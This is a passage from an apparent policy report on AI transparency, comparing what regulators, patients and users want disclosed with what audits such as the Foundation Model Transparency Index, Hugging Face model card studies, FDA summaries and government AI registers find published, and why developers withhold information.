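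Documentation takes staff time, and start-ups have less of it to spare than large companies like Google. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2025) estimated that the proposed cuts would save developers more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, or about 4,000 hours each, which is roughly the work of two full-time employees. But the estimate covers the whole proposal, which would have removed or changed dozens of requirements, most of them unrelated to AI. The final rule's estimated saving of $1.55 billion also covers more than the label, so neither figure shows the burden of the label alone.

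Lawmakers have mostly responded to the burden of documentation by reducing it for smaller companies. The AI Act lets small firms use a simpler form for the technical file, and the 2026 amendment extended this to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. SB 53 and the bank guidance have their own thresholds.

A simpler form for small companies is a sensible compromise if it requires the same evidence in fewer words. Exempting them would be harder to defend for medical software, because a start-up's mistake can harm a patient as much as a large company's. Company size is a better guide to risk for the models SB 53 covers, since only a rich developer can afford to train one.

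Trade secrets are a stronger objection to publishing evidence than to giving it to regulators, because a company can show its evidence to an authority without showing it to competitors. Under the AI Act, authorities can examine the data behind a high-risk system and, if tests and documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies, its source code, but they must keep what they learn confidential. SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets in what they publish if they describe and justify the omissions and keep the full version for five years.

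When only the regulator can see confidential documents, the public has to rely on it to review them. An outside audit can help, because the auditor can see the confidential material and publish only the conclusions. Auditors also need to be independent, which is difficult if the developer chooses and pays them. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to involve any.

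Some of the most useful evidence contains no trade secrets. Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. Readers can see from these figures that human review mattered, without access to the suppliers' code. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare also sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers without announcing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue to get the pilot's records.

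## Audits of what developers publish

Regulators can demand documents that the public never sees. To learn what the public can find out, researchers read what developers publish and count the kinds of information it contains. They have done this for large AI models, model cards, medical devices and government software. Rules for using a product are easy to find, but developers publish much less about its weaknesses, the people they tested it on and how to challenge its results.

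### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and other universities have scored the makers of foundation models, another name for general-purpose AI models, on transparency. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. It has 100 yes-or-no criteria, called indicators, and a company's score is the number it meets.

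The team based the indicators on research, changes in the industry and its experience with earlier editions. Outside reviewers commented on them. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens once people use it. All count equally, so a company gets the same credit for naming its supplier of computing power as for publishing a risk evaluation.

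In 2025, the team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven did, and the team used public sources to write reports on six others. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct the reports or add information, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Company | Score (of 100) | Change since 2024 | Main customers | Who wrote the report |
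|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Businesses | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Businesses | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | −9 | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Both | Index team |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Businesses | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Both | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Both | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Consumers | Company |
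| Alibaba | 26 | New | Both | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Both | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Consumers | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | New | Both | Index team |

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for those that serve both markets and 23 for the two that serve consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on the model's risks, so it asks about data and tests before buying. If so, companies publish this information mainly for corporate customers rather than for the people who use chatbots.

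The scores also measure cooperation, because a company that takes part can reveal things the team could not have found, such as how it organises its staff. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25.

Companies disclose the least about training data. They earned only 15% of the points for describing its size, languages and content, and for giving outsiders access to it. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing power, but 69% each for information about a model's release and for their rules on acceptable use.

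A company can let anyone download its model and still reveal little about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released models this way and averaged about 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open source.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published risk evaluations when they released their models. None revealed how much of the test material was also in the training data. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a model worked out the answers or reproduced them from its training data.

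### Why the average fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, mostly because the index covered different companies. The nine companies in both editions lost about six points on average, falling from 55 to 49. The other 11 points of the decline came from the departure of five developers that had averaged about 63 and the addition of four that averaged 21.5.

Even the six points are hard to interpret, because the criteria became stricter. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 are new, and the team produced the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. In 2024, a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for.

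Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, and AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Neither company gave that information in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

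The 2025 edition scored models that their makers have since replaced, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Newer audits use different questions, which can change the results considerably. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the EU AI Act's documentation rules. The models averaged 64% of the maximum, and the best was Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine companies on what they disclose about changes to a model after release. The companies averaged 44%. OpenAI ranked first, compared with seventh on the Stanford index, and Meta ranked last.

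Scores for training data may improve because EU law now requires public summaries of this data. Wan and colleagues matched their indicators to the official template for these summaries so that a later edition can measure the effect.

### Who model cards are for

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) audited the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 the site held 74,970 models, and the 32,111 that had a card accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used software to search each card for keywords that mark the standard sections.

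| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers seem to have written these cards for other developers. The training sections most often covered technical settings, such as how many examples the model processes at once. An engineer who wants to adapt the model needs these, but a hospital deciding whether to buy it would look first at the evaluation and limitations. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses included a warning against misuse.

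The software found performance figures in 26.9% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. The true share of cards with results could be higher, because some developers may have put their results under another heading.

Writing for developers is reasonable on a website for programmers, where few patients would look for information. The problem comes when a company builds a product on one of these models and has nothing to tell its customers about where the model fails.

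Tools automatically filled in about 85% of the environmental sections, so a completed section doesn't always mean that the author thought a reader would want it. This also suggests that developers will publish more if it takes no effort.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether more detailed model cards increase downloads. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, spending about 40 minutes on each, and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. The first batch of cards showed no clear effect, but weekly downloads rose by 29% in the second. Downloads are a poor measure of understanding, since a good description of a model's limits should persuade some people not to use it.

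These cards predate ChatGPT. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 newer cards and found that over 90% included evaluation metrics and about 60% mentioned uses the model was not meant for. Only about 20% covered interpretability. The sample is small and the scoring method differs, so this isn't good evidence that cards have improved.

### Medical devices

Audits of medical AI have found missing information that matters more to patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, published in 2025, checked the FDA's public summaries. The summaries for 95.5% of devices gave no demographic information about study participants, and those for 91.3% gave no assessment of bias. The few summaries that described participants showed that people from ethnic minorities were underrepresented.

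Reporting is slightly better for newer devices. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 15.5% had public summaries that reported race or ethnicity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fewer than a fifth reported complete figures for sensitivity (the share of ill people a device flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it does not flag). A hospital needs both figures to work out how often an alert will be right on its own wards, so it could not do this from the public summary for most of these devices.

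Regulators elsewhere don't get more information published. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covered 20 products approved in Japan, and none came with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three came with results by make of scanner. One of these, which looks for lung nodules, caught 65% of them on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, with 1.3 to 2.0 false alarms per patient depending on the make. A radiologist could use those figures straight away, and they show that a detailed breakdown is possible.

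In Europe, *A trustworthy AI reality-check* looked for public information on medium- to high-risk radiology software. For most products, it found nothing on how the company collected its training data or which patients the data came from, and four products had no published validation results. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* explains that EU rules require a public summary only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most medical AI.

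A company may have given the regulator information that its public summary omits. The 2025 audit of FDA summaries acknowledges this, though it expects the summaries to include most data on safety and effectiveness. Doctors and patients can't use the omitted information, whether or not the regulator has it. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that longer summaries might not be enough, because a document can contain a lot of technical detail and still give outsiders little basis for judging fairness.

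### Government registers

Some governments publish registers of the AI systems they use. For *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues read all 409 entries in the Canadian federal government's first register, released in November 2025. About 86% of the systems were for internal use. Almost a quarter of the entries did not specify the data involved, and few explained how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes.

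Many entries do not mention possible errors, even for systems that sort cases or summarise documents. The entry for a tool that checks identity documents uses the phrase "when certain criteria are met" but does not discuss the poor images or new kinds of fraud that might cause it to fail. Das and colleagues conclude that the register lets people see government AI but does not help them contest what it does. They studied only the register, so some departments may explain their systems better elsewhere.

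Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in the register, and a reader can't tell whether the rest have no AI or haven't reported it. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) has better evidence on coverage, because its auditors asked organisations directly. Seventy of them reported 433 AI systems, and only 5% of those systems were in the Dutch register.

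Completion rates can mislead too. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) found that Argentina's entries were 100% complete and American ones only 54.9%. But Argentina's form has five fields and the American form 21, so the average American entry has more than twice as many fields filled in. Across all the registers, fields about contesting a decision or holding an agency to account were much less common than others. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) reports that a standard used by European cities marks some fields as required, but taking part is voluntary and nobody enforces the requirements.

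### What people ask for and what they can find

The table compares the audits with the requests in the interviews, surveys and rules described earlier. The percentages come from different kinds of product, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Information | Who asks for it | How often auditors found it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Not a common request | All 13 model developers |
| Permitted and forbidden uses | Chatbot users, in part | All 13 model developers |
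| Tests of capabilities | Patients, clinicians, regulators | 12 of 13 model developers |
| How the developer trained the model | Engineers, regulators | 74% of model cards |
| Risk evaluations at release | Regulators | 4 of 13 model developers |
| Known limits | Patients, clinicians, regulators | 17% of model cards |
| Complete sensitivity and specificity | Clinicians, regulators | Under 20% of AI devices authorised by the FDA in 2024 |
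| Who took part in the tests | Patients, clinicians, regulators | 4.5% of FDA-cleared AI devices |
| Results by age, sex or ethnicity | Patients, clinicians, regulators | None of 20 Japanese radiology products |
| How to contest a decision | Patients, loan applicants | Uncommon in government registers |

Patients, clinicians and regulators all want to know whom a developer tested its product on and how well it worked for them. Hardly any companies publish this information, and it is the widest gap between what these groups want to know and what developers disclose.

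Disclosures about permitted uses only partly match what patients need. A company's acceptable use policy mostly lists what the company forbids, but someone asking a chatbot about a headache, as in the survey by Smith and colleagues, needs to know what the model does badly.

Some of the missing information would matter little to patients. Ten of the 13 model developers disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact, but the Geneva panel ranked that subject last. The Stanford index reflects what researchers and policymakers consider important. Its 2025 edition dropped the indicators that came closest to measuring recourse, which covered whether a company justifies its enforcement of usage rules and lets users appeal.

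No audit of this kind can show how often hospitals tell patients about their own cases, such as whether software read their scan.

### What counting leaves out

A published figure may be wrong. The accuracy that Epic reported for its sepsis model would have counted as a disclosure in any of these audits, although the model did much worse in outside testing.

The information developers publish may be useless to most readers. IBM earned a point on the Stanford index partly by publishing a score of 0.87 for deception on a test called ATTAQ, where higher is better. An engineer could compare that score with other models' scores, but it wouldn't help a bank customer decide whether to believe the bank's chatbot. Most end-users have never heard of the model cards where such figures appear.

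Auditors also miss published information. For the six companies that did not write their own reports, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search the same sources as the human team. The agent found information the humans had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the humans found information the agent had missed on an average of eight. The final scores include both sets of findings, but other audits may count information as unpublished when it was just hard to find. Hard-to-find information is still a problem for the public, since few patients would search as long as a team of experts.

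### Why developers withhold information

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and kept private to protect its competitive advantage. Google argued that if it published its computing power along with a model's size, design and data, competitors could work out its approach.

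The best reply is that IBM and Writer disclosed their computing power, energy use and costs and are still in business. IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. But this was a fairly small model, and a company with a leading one has more to lose. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, proposes that, as a modest first step, companies publish how much computing power they used to train each model. Google mainly objects to publishing several figures together, so its objection is weaker against this proposal.

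The three highest scorers in the index all serve businesses, although one company that refused to take part said that this sort of transparency was not appropriate for such firms.

Google also gave security reasons. Someone who knew where it collected training data could plant harmful material there, a tactic called data poisoning. This is a good argument against listing exact sources, but a weak one against publishing the amount of data or the mix of languages. Wan and colleagues point out that both Google and Anthropic describe how they protect their models from theft, so the companies evidently think a general account of security is safe to publish.

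Governments also worry about people gaming their systems. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets departments withhold details for this reason, or to protect safety, law enforcement or commercial interests. A tax office could reasonably keep secret which transactions its fraud software looks for, but still publish how often the software flags innocent people and how they can appeal.

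Companies seldom cite legal exposure as a reason for withholding information, but Wan and colleagues think it matters. Copyright owners have sued several developers over training data, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. A published list of risks could also help an injured customer sue. Companies publish more about capabilities than risks, which fits this explanation, but they would do the same if they only wanted to advertise. Fear of lawsuits is understandable, but it is a poor reason for lawmakers to accept, because the people with a claim are among those who most need the information.

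These reasons do little to justify leaving out who took part in a medical device's tests. Reporting the ages and sexes of test patients gives competitors little to copy and hackers nothing to use. It might reveal that the manufacturer tested the device on very few older women, which could reduce sales, but a hospital that treats many older women needs to know that before it buys.
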